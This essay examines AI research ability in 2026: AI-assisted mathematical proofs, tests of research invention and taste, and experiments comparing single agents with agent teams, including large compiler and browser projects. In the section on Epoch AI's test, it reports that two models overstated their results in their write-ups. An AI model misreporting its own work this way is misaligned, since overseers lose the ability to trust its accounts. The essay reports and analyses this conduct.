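Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, criticized Amodei's phrase on the *Big Technology* podcast the same month. He said a language model might soon feel like having a PhD at your side, but it would still be a huge memory with good retrieval, unable to invent solutions to new problems. This goes further than Wolf, who doubted only that models would come up with the problems. LeCun thinks human-level AI needs a different design, built on "world models" that learn to predict how the physical world behaves, and he left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that develops them.

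### Mathematics in 2026

AI's results in research mathematics in 2025 fitted both objections fairly well. Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, on 67 problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the system slightly improved the best known solution on 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on eight. Gómez-Serrano thought a specialist might have obtained any one of these results with a few months of work.

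The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is the most famous open problem in mathematics. It concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A smooth formula estimates how many primes lie below a number x, and the hypothesis implies that the error never grows much faster than √x × log x. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and if the hypothesis is true, the estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million.

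The Riemann hypothesis says where all the important zeros of a certain function lie. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that a staff member had asked an unreleased version of Claude to prove it. The attempt failed, but the model unexpectedly raised the share of those zeros proven to lie there from 41.6% to 67.2%. In October OpenAI's AI proved a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, and human experts have worked through that proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Williams (2026) notes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

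*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length Alpöge's account of who did what. He had worked with Claude for months. He steered the work towards combining two quite different ideas that appeared together in a simplified setting, then picked out the harder setting that resembled it. From there, he writes, Claude "far outpaced" him.

Alpöge's example of Claude's contribution starts from an older argument by Sergei Stepanov, which settles a version of the hypothesis for number systems built from polynomials. Stepanov constructed a function that equals zero many times over at the points he wanted to count. Being zero "many times over" is a notion from calculus with no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude imitated it with theta lifts, a technique for turning one kind of highly symmetric function into another. To control a weighted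 count of the primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, or a million lifts when X is a trillion. Alpöge expected this suggestion to astonish other mathematicians, and he says there were dozens of such moments.

Only he saw how the work was divided, and he works for the company that sells Claude. But he credits himself with a substantial part, and outsiders agree. Konstantin Kakaes writes in *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, that the result seems to have required its human guide's expertise, unlike other recent AI results. By contrast, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that most of the hundreds of results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt each.

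The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. The day after the announcement, the organizations behind Lean and its mathematical library used several independently written checkers to confirm that the code proves the hypothesis. No readable version exists. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge put the written argument at about 60,000 pages. He had first said over 250,000, which he later admitted was a joke. Tao had said in March that mathematicians prize the problem partly because a proof would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Nobody can say how new the proof's ideas are until people have extracted them.

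In a second case from the same week, the people contributed far less. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that joins every point of a network, such as the shortest set of cables that connects a group of towns. Computer scientists had wanted to know for decades whether a program can always find one in linear time, meaning time proportional to the number of possible links. A 1995 method by David Karger, Philip Klein and Robert Tarjan achieved this on average by making random choices, and in 2000 Bernard Chazelle came extremely close without randomness. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song solved the problem in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026). They wrote that the main ideas, the part of the work that LeCun thought a language model could not do, were "entirely generated by AI", "with minimal human intellectual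 intervention". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson quoted the passage in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The AI was OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra, and the three researchers checked, simplified and explained its argument.

Other results of 2026 went against what experts expected. In July Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old belief about when a polynomial transformation can run backwards, as Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* describes. In October OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, on which computer scientists had built many other results. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced it in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any choice of values for n true-or-false variables satisfies a list of conditions with three variables each. According to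 the hypothesis, there is some constant c above zero for which every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on a blog by two computer scientists, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm, which is roughly

2^(n × log log n / √log n)

The fraction log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so it eventually drops below any positive constant c. But it shrinks so slowly that it is still close to 1 at a million variables, where the algorithm saves almost nothing. Even so, a widely used theoretical assumption is false.

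There is also some evidence of invention. OpenAI's October results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems even a slightly better approximation than current methods give is out of reach. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for most of her career. In messages her husband published (Aaronson, in *Shtetl-Optimized*), she wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", an unfamiliar way of encoding information with a recursive construction. She also called the paper horribly written and full of irrelevant citations.

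LeCun's claim that such systems cannot solve new problems was therefore wrong, at least in mathematics. He could reply that developers now train models on automatically scored problems, which goes beyond the text prediction he was criticizing, but Amodei's forecast never depended on text prediction alone. Wolf was wrong about agreeableness, because a model that could only echo the experts would have looked for evidence in favor of the exponential-time hypothesis.

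The other half of Wolf's objection still stands, because people asked all of these questions. Riemann posed his in 1859, and computer scientists had been asking about spanning trees for decades. On November 23 Anthropic released a proof of Leslie Valiant's 1970s conjecture that two classes of algebraic problems, VP and VNP, are different. OpenAI released its own proof later the same day. Two rival companies had picked the same famous problem, which suggests that their models still work on problems people have already posed. Even Anthropic's unplanned result in August improved a bound that mathematicians had been raising for decades.

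Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that the proof may be mathematics' "Move 37" moment, a reference to a 2016 AlphaGo move that professional players at first took for a mistake. On Wolf's analogy, the proof would still be a brilliant move in a game that people invented. But Wolf's distinction between asking and answering questions is hard to apply to a long proof, because the solver has to pose thousands of smaller problems along the way. For example, nobody had asked what happens when one chains √X theta lifts together. Wolf's remark that answers are often obvious once someone has found the question also fits poorly with a problem that stood for 167 years.

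### Research without a known answer

In 2025, Wolf proposed giving a model a topic on which people had made a discovery too recent for its training data, and seeing whether it reached the same idea. Epoch AI ran a similar test for AI research in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked models to invent a method of training AI, and compared the results with a recent human method that two of the models had not seen. The models spent thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups.

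Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, and their training data already described the human method, so their scores are weak evidence of an ability to invent. Any test of this kind stops measuring invention once developers train a model on text that describes the discovery. Epoch AI's result also covers only one problem in one field, and developers have since replaced both of the models that took the test unaided. It is still the most direct check of Wolf's claim so far, and the models did badly even though Epoch AI had supplied the question.

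*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) avoided leaked answers by giving agents two research questions whose human answers were still unpublished. The original researchers judged the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers rejected both studies. Two questions are too few to estimate how often agents would succeed, and the researchers may have judged harshly because they had just answered the same questions themselves. Still, the gap between engineering and research matters because Amodei's definition of the country of geniuses requires both skills. A million agents that could write code and run experiments but not produce an acceptable study would still need someone to decide what they should do.

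That decision depends on research taste, which Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested in *TASTE*, a different benchmark from the TasteVal used in the economic models of AI research. They showed models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' choice 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error on the model's score is about ten percentage points either way, so its lead over guessing may be slight. They estimated that human judges would agree 77% of the time, so the experts' choices are also far from certain.

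Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026. Some scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it, though the sample is small enough for bad luck to explain a score below 50%. It is harder to explain why the same model, which supplied the main ideas for the spanning-tree algorithm that month, showed no sign of judging research proposals better than chance. One possible reason is that the experts' preferences in AI safety reflect the fashions of a young field, so a model could disagree with them and be right. Settling this would require carrying out the proposals.

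### Results that someone can check

Amodei's distinction between tasks whose results are easy to verify and those whose results are hard to verify would explain much of this pattern. Developers train a model partly through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts a task many times and they adjust its weights to make successful attempts more likely. This requires a reliable way to score each attempt. Proof checkers and software tests provide scores with very little effort, so a model can practice mathematics and coding on a very large scale. For a research proposal or a novel, developers have to rely on the judgment of people or another model, who are slower and easier to fool.

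In the interview with Patel, Amodei argued that skills spread from tasks that are easy to verify to tasks that aren't, as they did in earlier models. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on a narrow range of fiction, as he remembers it, and it did poorly on other kinds of text. GPT-2, trained on a broad sample of the web, began to do tasks that nobody had trained it for. He thinks reinforcement learning is following the same path, from mathematics competitions to code and then to many other tasks. Patel objected that the emphasis on verification suggests that models generalize poorly, since people learn both kinds of task. Amodei disagreed, but said he could be wrong if models master everything verifiable and carry over only part of that skill to other tasks.

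The findings of late 2026 look more like that world than like the one Amodei expects, but models are improving quickly. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) tracks a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks with checkable answers, most of them in software, and METR estimates that horizons double about every 3.6 months. METR also found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, which supports Amodei's view. If the trend held, models would reach projects of 1,000 hours, about six months of full-time work, by mid-2028.

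A time horizon measures how long a task takes a competent person, so it is of little use for measuring genius. No one has proved or disproved the Riemann hypothesis in 167 years, so the problem can't be given a length on this scale. A model could also have a horizon of 1,000 hours on well-defined software projects and still be bad at choosing which projects to work on.

The task in the Epoch AI test was verifiable, since a training method either improves the score or doesn't, but the models still failed. The important factor seems to be how much time and money each check takes. A model working in Lean can test a step at once and try again thousands of times, whereas every idea about training requires a training run, and a few thousand dollars buys only a limited number. Checks in laboratory science can be harder still, because they may take months and use up animals or patients. This applies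 to Amodei's own example of a discovery like CRISPR. Biologists can verify that an enzyme cuts the right gene, but they couldn't have verified in advance that a strange repeated sequence in bacteria was worth years of study. Biology does have a prominent AI result, the enzyme system that Anthropic said about 950 Claude agents had found in September 2026, but a large team produced it and scientists dispute its originality.

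How useful the copies are also depends on how easily their work can be checked. If a model proves a hard theorem once in a thousand attempts, a datacenter can run several thousand attempts and use Lean to find one that works. Without such a checker, a person or a model has to judge which result is best. Suppose copies write 64 research proposals, and a model picks the best in a six-round knockout tournament, comparing two at a time. A judge that prefers the better proposal 60% of the time, the best score on TASTE, would pick the best of the 64 with a probability of 0.6^6, or about 5%. Choosing at random would succeed 1.6% of the time, and judges who are right 77% of the time would succeed 21% of the time. These figures treat agreement with experts as correctness and assume that the judge's verdicts are independent from round to round. If a judge that favors the best proposal once tends to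 favor it again, the 5% is too low, though the true figure can't exceed 60%.

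## Controlled experiments with teams of agents

Amodei's definition requires copies that can "work together in the same way humans would collaborate". Nobody can test this directly because AI that capable doesn't exist yet, but since 2025 researchers have run many experiments comparing single agents with teams of agents on the same tasks. Teams do much better than single agents on some kinds of work and much worse on others.

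### Team designs

Researchers mostly use four designs. In the first, independent copies attempt the same task without contact, and a program pools their answers, for instance by taking a vote. In the second, an agent called the orchestrator divides a task among subordinate agents and combines their results. In the third, peers with no leader exchange messages, criticize each other's answers and settle on one. The fourth is a hybrid that has an orchestrator but also lets the subordinates talk among themselves.

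Every message costs tokens twice, because one agent writes it and another reads it. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, a 2026 paper on teams with a fixed budget, gives the cost of a chain of agents that work one after another. If each agent spends x tokens on its own work and passes m tokens to the next, a chain with L handoffs costs about

(L + 1)x + 2mL

Ten agents that each spend 2,000 tokens thinking and pass on 1,000-token summaries use 38,000 tokens, including 18,000 for communication. A single agent could spend nearly all 38,000 on the problem.

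Messages also lose information. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, explain this with a theorem called the data processing inequality. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent has in front of it, and M the messages that a team makes out of C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I(Y; X) measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. A summary can't contain more about the answer than the material it summarizes, so an ideal agent that sees everything does at least as well as one that sees only the messages.

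The theorem applies only if the single agent makes full use of C, but real models overlook things in long or confusing material. It also assumes that the messages contain nothing from outside C. When subordinates search the web or open files that the single agent would not have reached, they add information, and the theorem no longer gives a reason to prefer the single agent.

### One agent against a team

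The largest comparison, by researchers at Google and MIT, is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025). It tested a single agent and the four team designs on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A revised version from 2026 covers 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark. Every design had the same prompts and tools and a matched reasoning budget, which averaged 4,800 tokens per attempt.

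The table gives the share of tasks completed in financial analysis, where teams did best, and in PlanCraft, where they did worst, along with the average. PlanCraft tests crafting objects in the game Minecraft. A turn is one round of reasoning and response.

| Design | Financial analysis | Minecraft crafting | Average of all six benchmarks | Turns per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 35% | 57% | 47% | 7 |
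| Independent copies | 55% | 17% | 37% | 11 |
| Orchestrator | 63% | 28% | 46% | 28 |
| Peers | 61% | 33% | 48% | 26 |
| Hybrid | 60% | 35% | 45% | 44 |

The orchestrator's 63% in finance is 80.8% higher than the single agent's score. The work divides naturally, so the orchestrator could assign one agent to the news, another to company filings and a third to the effects on operations. The single agent went through the sources in turn and covered too few of them.

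In Minecraft, a single agent makes a diorite wall in three steps: it looks up the recipe, moves six diorite blocks onto the crafting grid and crafts the wall. When a team did the same task, the orchestrator gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third. Looking up the recipe takes no time and every agent can see the inventory, so only the third agent did anything necessary, while the team's messages used up the budget. Every team design did 39% to 70% worse than the single agent.

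Effects on the other four benchmarks were mostly smaller. Teams of peers did 9% better than one agent at web research, but all four team designs did 2 to 15% worse at fixing software bugs. Averaged over all the experiments, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents, but the result depended heavily on the task. This pattern fits Amdahl's law, with an added penalty for coordination.

Kim and colleagues also estimated how errors grow as they pass between agents. Relative to a single agent, independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times. Teams with an orchestrator amplified them 4.4 times, because the orchestrator can catch mistakes before it combines the pieces. These figures are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in each run's record, and not of how much more often teams fail. Independent teams failed 63% of tasks and single agents 53%, a ratio of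 only about 1.2. The independent design was also unusually crude, since it joined the copies' answers without a vote or any other comparison.

The study's best-known practical result is that extra agents help when a single agent completes fewer than about 45% of the tasks, and hurt above that. When a single agent already does well, a team has little room to improve on it but still has the overhead of communicating. This rule correctly predicted whether the best team would beat the single agent in 15 of 16 further cases. But each case had only 20 tasks, so its result was uncertain by around 20 percentage points, and a user would not know in advance which of the four team designs was best. The term in the statistical model that produces the 45% threshold is also no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for all the data coming from six benchmarks.

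### Later tests with newer models

Yang and Shi (2026) tested the 45% rule on customer service in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users*. A simulated customer of an airline, a shop or a telephone company asks for help, and the agent has to follow company policy while changing records in a database. In the team version, an orchestrator talked to the customer, a second agent handled the database and a third advised on policy. They ran about 7,950 conversations with six small and mid-sized models, including Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and limited each team's tokens based on what the single agent used.

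The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and company that passed Yang and Shi's basic checks, and tied in the other. The average loss was 28 points. In the two cases where the 45% rule predicted a gain, the team lost by 13 and 22 points. When Yang and Shi removed the token limit, the team at best matched the single agent, and used 5.5 times as many tokens as the single agent typically did.

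The team lost partly because of how Yang and Shi built it. The orchestrator never saw the technical descriptions of the database tools, and when the database agent was ordered to change a record, it failed to carry out the order exactly as written about three-quarters of the time. Yang and Shi prepared a fix but did not rerun the whole experiment with it. In one case, changing the simulated customer turned a tie into a 10-point gain for the team. The experiment is good evidence that a plausible-looking team can do much worse than one agent, but weaker evidence that every team would.

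Tran and Kiela gave single agents and teams the same total number of thinking tokens on questions that require chaining several facts together. With 1,000 tokens, a single agent answered an average of 41.8% correctly across four models and two sets of questions, while the best of five team designs, a debate, answered 38.8%. With 10,000 tokens, the single agent scored 42.6% and the best team 42.3%. Teams did clearly better only with 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning. Tran and Kiela then tested a series of Gemini models without a token limit. Both the single agent and the team they compared it with did better with stronger models, and the single agent usually stayed slightly ahead.

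They also replaced some of the words in the text the agents read with random ones. The single agent still did better when 30% of the words were replaced, but the team was clearly better at 70%, since working in separate steps made it harder for false information to disrupt the reasoning. This fits the theorem's first condition, that the single agent loses its advantage when it can't make good use of what it reads.

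Kim and colleagues tested teams of up to nine agents with two Gemini models and found that performance did not keep rising with team size. The weaker model did best with seven agents, and the stronger one with fewer. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), a study of agents that build web applications, found that token use per agent was lowest in teams of about eight and rose as more agents were added. Eight is close to the size of a human project team, but the lowest token use per agent does not show that eight agents build the best application.

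### Reading and writing

In June 2025 two AI companies gave opposite advice about teams of agents. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* described the Research feature of its Claude chatbot, in which a lead agent plans a search, starts several subagents that search in parallel, and writes the answer. With Claude Opus 4 as the leader and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents, the system scored 90.2% higher than a single Opus 4 agent on an internal test. One task was to list every board member of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided the companies among its subagents and succeeded, while the single agent searched them one by one and failed.

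The 90.2% gain Anthropic reported is weaker evidence than the results of Kim and colleagues. Anthropic did not publish the tasks, so nobody else can repeat the test. It also gave only the relative gain, which would be about the same for a rise from 10% to 19% as for one from 50% to 95%. The company had a product to promote, and the test involved searching for many separate facts, the sort of task on which one would expect a team to do best.

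The token budgets were also unequal. By Anthropic's figures, a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and a team about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as one agent. Anthropic found that the number of tokens explained about 80% of the variation in scores on a test of web research, and concluded that teams work mainly because they use enough tokens to solve the problem. This conclusion goes against the company's interest, which makes the rest of its account more credible.

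Spending more tokens may still be the right choice. A single agent eventually stops improving with a larger budget, as Tran and Kiela's did after about 1,000 tokens, and it can hold only a limited amount of text in one session. A team can use many more tokens productively and finish sooner because its members work at the same time. Comparisons with equal tokens show which design makes the best use of scarce chips. The owner of a large datacenter might care more about how much all the agents together can get done in a month, and Anthropic's result is relevant to that question even though the token budgets were unequal.

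Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, gave the opposite advice in a post titled "Don't Build Multi-Agents". He explained his reasons again in jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), where he compared dividing work among agents to a game of telephone. His example is a copy of the mobile game Flappy Bird, in which a bird flies between green pipes. An orchestrator asks one subagent for the background and another for the bird. The first misunderstands and builds scenery in the style of Super Mario, and the second makes a bird that doesn't match the scenery and moves the wrong way. The orchestrator then has to combine the mismatched pieces.

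Yan drew two principles from such cases. The first is that agents should share everything they have done, not just individual messages. The second is that every action involves unstated decisions, which can conflict if different agents make them separately. He therefore recommended that a single agent do the work from beginning to end.

The two companies were mostly discussing different kinds of work. Subagents that read can't damage each other's results and at worst read the same page twice, while subagents that write have to produce parts that fit together. Anthropic noted that most coding tasks offer less parallel work than research does, and that agents were not yet good at coordinating in real time. In early versions of its system, agents started 50 subagents for simple questions and distracted one another with constant updates.

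*CooperBench* (Khatua and Zhu, 2026) is a benchmark of more than 600 tasks in which two agents each add a feature to the same software. The features can be built separately but may conflict if the agents do not coordinate. The success rate was on average 30% lower when two agents worked together than when one agent did both tasks. Agents sent vague or badly timed messages, broke promises about which parts of the code they would change, and misjudged what their partner was doing. Occasionally they divided up roles or negotiated without being told to.

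Cognition has since changed its position. In April 2026 Yan, who had been a prominent sceptic, wrote that a narrower kind of team now works, in which several agents contribute ideas but only one changes the code. ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026) lists arrangements such as having one agent write code and another review it, or having a small, cheap model get help from a larger one with the hard parts. Devin can also delegate parts of a large task to other copies of itself, each on its own virtual machine. Ten months of better models and more careful design changed Yan's mind, but his advice still avoids having several agents write the same thing at once.

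### How teams fail

The most widely used account of what goes wrong is *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, which Mert Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. They sorted the failures of agent teams into 14 types, and *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) puts their collection at 1,642 recorded runs from seven software frameworks. The types form three groups:

- In failures of system design, agents ignore the task's instructions, step outside their role or repeat work.
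- In misalignment between agents, they withhold information, ignore what another agent told them or press on when they should ask a question.
- In failures of verification, they stop too early or approve a wrong result.

One of their examples involves a supervisor agent and an agent that operates a phone app. The supervisor needs a person's contact details and tells the phone agent to log in with an email address as the username. The phone agent reads in the app's documentation that the username has to be a phone number, but it doesn't tell the supervisor. It tries the email address anyway and gets an error. The supervisor doesn't ask why the login failed, so the team never gets the details. Both agents could have solved the problem if the supervisor had known what the phone agent had read. A single agent doing the whole job would have had the instruction and the documentation in the same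 session.

Withholding information is a rare failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) breaks failures down by the same 14 types and attributes 0.8% to withheld information, compared with 11.8% to ignoring the task's instructions and 9.1% to approving a wrong result. The types that involve misalignment between agents together account for about a third. A single agent can also ignore instructions, so a large part of the failures in teams would also occur with one agent.

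More communication between agents doesn't always improve a team's results. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examines teams of agents that forecast the outcomes of prediction markets. In one case, one agent had the right answer, but the others' criticism made the team abandon it. In another, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident probability without checking that the earlier ones had found any real evidence. Human committees make both mistakes too. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) argues that the failures of agent teams often resemble those of human teams but can be more common.

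The percentages are approximate because an AI model did most of the labeling. Human experts agreed well with each other when they applied Cemri and colleagues' categories, but *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for agent teams, found that different AI judges can assign different causes to the same failure.

Cemri and colleagues argued that better models would not be enough to remove these failures, because even an organization of very capable people can fail if its structure is bad. If they are right, a country of geniuses could have the same failures despite the ability of its members. The argument is more convincing for some types of failure than for others. A better model should ignore fewer instructions and notice more wrong results, but it can't act on a fact that another agent hasn't shared, although it may be more likely to ask.

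### Shared mistakes

Voting is the simplest way to use many copies, because they don't need to exchange messages. If each of three voters is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. This rises to 99.6% with 15 voters and practically 100% with a million.

AI models' errors are correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice tests and found that, on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked randomly among the wrong answers to a four-option question, they would have agreed a third of the time. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

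Suppose every copy gets the same 15% of the questions wrong. On the other 85%, each copy errs independently about 6% of the time, so it is still right 80% of the time overall. A majority vote of three copies is now right 84% of the time, and a vote of 15 is right 85% of the time. A million voters do no better than 15, because they all get the same questions wrong.

A similar limit applies when copies estimate a quantity and someone averages the results. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of r, then N copies are worth as much as

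N / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

independent ones. As N grows, this approaches 1/r. With a correlation of 0.25, a million copies are worth four independent estimates.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) reports a test of 15 models in which those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

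These were different models, whereas copies of one model have identical weights. The copies' answers still vary because models choose each token partly at random, but the copies share the misconceptions they learned in training. Kim and colleagues tried to add variety by mixing models within a team. Mixed teams with an orchestrator did 12.6 points worse on average than teams of only the stronger model, and mixed teams of peers did 2 points better, mostly because of their strongest member.

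As in mathematics, much therefore depends on whether someone can check the answers. With a reliable checker, the relevant figure for the Colombian test would be 98.4%. Without one, the population does about as well as its most common answer. Neither method helps when a question misleads every copy.

### Small teams, short tasks

All these teams were tiny compared with a country. Kim and colleagues fitted a formula to the number of turns that teams of n agents needed, and it grows faster than the team does:

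turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

For ten agents, the formula predicts about 157 turns. For the roughly 950 agents Anthropic used in its enzyme search, it predicts about 370,000 turns for a task that one agent finishes in seven. Nobody would organize 950 agents that way, so the formula probably isn't reliable for large groups. It does suggest that a design that works for four agents will not work for a thousand.

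The tasks were also short. An attempt in the main study took a few thousand tokens, which fit easily in a model's context window, and the data processing inequality gives a single agent its biggest advantage when it can see all the information at once. A project that takes weeks would fill the context window of any current model many times over. A lone agent would then have to write notes for its next session, and those notes lose information just as messages between teammates do. Short tests therefore probably overstate the advantage of working alone on long projects. They may also understate the damage from mistakes that nobody notices for days.

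Developers also had not trained most of these agents to cooperate. In a typical experiment, a prompt assigns a role such as orchestrator or critic to a model that was trained to work alone. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicts that developers will train models for teamwork directly. Amodei's definition allows for this, since it mentions extra training for groups of specialists. The models that Kim and colleagues tested are already out of date, and if training improves teamwork as much as it has improved programming, results from 2025 and 2026 soon will be too.

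Better models could make teams either more or less useful compared with a single agent. A stronger agent needs less help, which is the idea behind the 45% rule, but it also writes clearer messages and divides work more sensibly, as Cognition's change of position suggests. Copies that meet Amodei's definition should be skilled at managing and cooperating.

None of these comparisons included teams of people, so they don't directly test whether agents collaborate "in the same way humans would". People in teams duplicate work, misunderstand each other and outvote the one member who is right. A team of agents could do worse than a single agent on every benchmark here and still cooperate about as well as a human team. To find out, researchers would have to give the same long project to teams of agents and teams of people.

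## Large agent teams in real projects

The controlled experiments mostly gave a few agents tasks that took minutes. In 2026 several companies had larger teams work on single projects for hours, days or weeks, and the people who ran the projects described what happened. These case reports have no control groups, and companies tend to publish the projects that worked. But they show how a large group of copies can divide a long job, which short tests can't.

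### A C compiler

In early 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler, a program that translates code in the C programming language into instructions a processor can run. He describes the project in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents read about 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, at a cost of just under $20,000. They produced 100,000 lines of code that could compile the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor.

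The agents had no orchestrator and sent each other no messages. Each worked on its own copy of the code. To claim a task, an agent put a small text file named after the task in a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git, the program that merges programmers' changes, rejected the later claim, and the agent that made it picked another task. When an agent finished, it merged the others' changes into its own, uploaded the result and deleted its claim file. A simple loop then started a new session, in which the agent worked out the state of the project from the code, notes and tests.

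Each agent worked only with the shared files, so nobody had to write or read reports. But the agents often had to reconcile conflicting changes to the same code, which Carlini found they could do.

The method worked while many separate tests were failing, because each agent could choose a different one. But compiling Linux was one enormous task. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes, so the team did no better than a single agent. Carlini got around this with GCC, a standard compiler that programmers have been refining since the 1980s. He had GCC compile most of the Linux files, chosen at random, and left the rest to the agents' compiler. If the resulting system failed, the fault lay in the agents' share, so each agent could look for bugs in different files. This solution required Carlini to see why the team had stalled. It also required a finished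 compiler to compare against, which a team building something truly new would not have had.

InfoQ's headline, *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026), is accurate in saying "almost", because Carlini put his own effort into the agents' environment. He collected the tests, shortened their output so that it wouldn't fill an agent's context, and added a quick mode that ran a small sample, because agents would otherwise spend hours on full test runs. He found that the tests had to be nearly perfect, or the agents would solve the wrong problem. He also assigned one agent to merge duplicate code, since agents often rewrote functions that already existed, and others to work on speed, documentation and criticism of the design.

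The compiler can't generate the 16-bit code that Linux needs to start on x86 processors, so it relies on GCC for that step. The programs it compiles also run more slowly than those GCC compiles with all of GCC's optimizations turned off. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used LLVM compiler tools, reviewed the code. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Lattner called it a "competent textbook implementation" of the sort a strong undergraduate team might write. That is far from a Nobel laureate's work, and compilers are among the best-documented programs. But the project cost only about as much as a professional programmer earns in a month or two.

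### A web browser

Cursor, which sells an AI code editor, tried similar work with far more agents. Its engineer Wilson Lin described the experiments in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026). Hundreds of agents worked on a single project at once, writing over a million lines of code and using trillions of tokens. The best-known project was a web browser called FastRender. Lin had first tried a single agent, but the task was too large for it, according to Plushcap's *Towards self-driving codebases*, a summary of Cursor's follow-up post.

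The agents in Lin's first team were equals that coordinated through one shared file listing who was doing what. They had to lock the file before claiming a task, but they held the lock too long or failed to release it, and twenty agents got through about as much work as two or three. In the economists' formula, this corresponds to a parallelization exponent of about 0.3, close to the values measured in human research. Carlini's agents avoided waiting for a shared lock, probably because each task had its own file.

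Under looser rules, with nobody in charge, the agents made small, safe changes and avoided the hard parts. ZenML's *Scaling Multi-Agent Autonomous Coding Systems* (2026) cites this risk aversion and the locks as the reasons Cursor stopped using a team of equal agents.

The design that worked was a hierarchy. Planner agents read the code, created tasks, and could appoint sub-planners for particular areas. Each worker took one task, finished it, and uploaded the result without consulting other workers. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decided whether to go on, and the next cycle started with fresh sessions. Lin also tried an "integrator" agent that checked everyone's changes, but dropped it because it delayed the others.

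At the project's peak, about 2,000 agents were working on the browser at once, Lin told Willison in an interview, *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (2026). Two thousand agents form about two million pairs, so a team that size can function only if almost none of those pairs communicate. When Lin required every change to be free of errors, one small mistake stopped all the agents, and many of them tried to fix it at once and got in each other's way. He decided to allow a small, steady rate of errors and fix them later.

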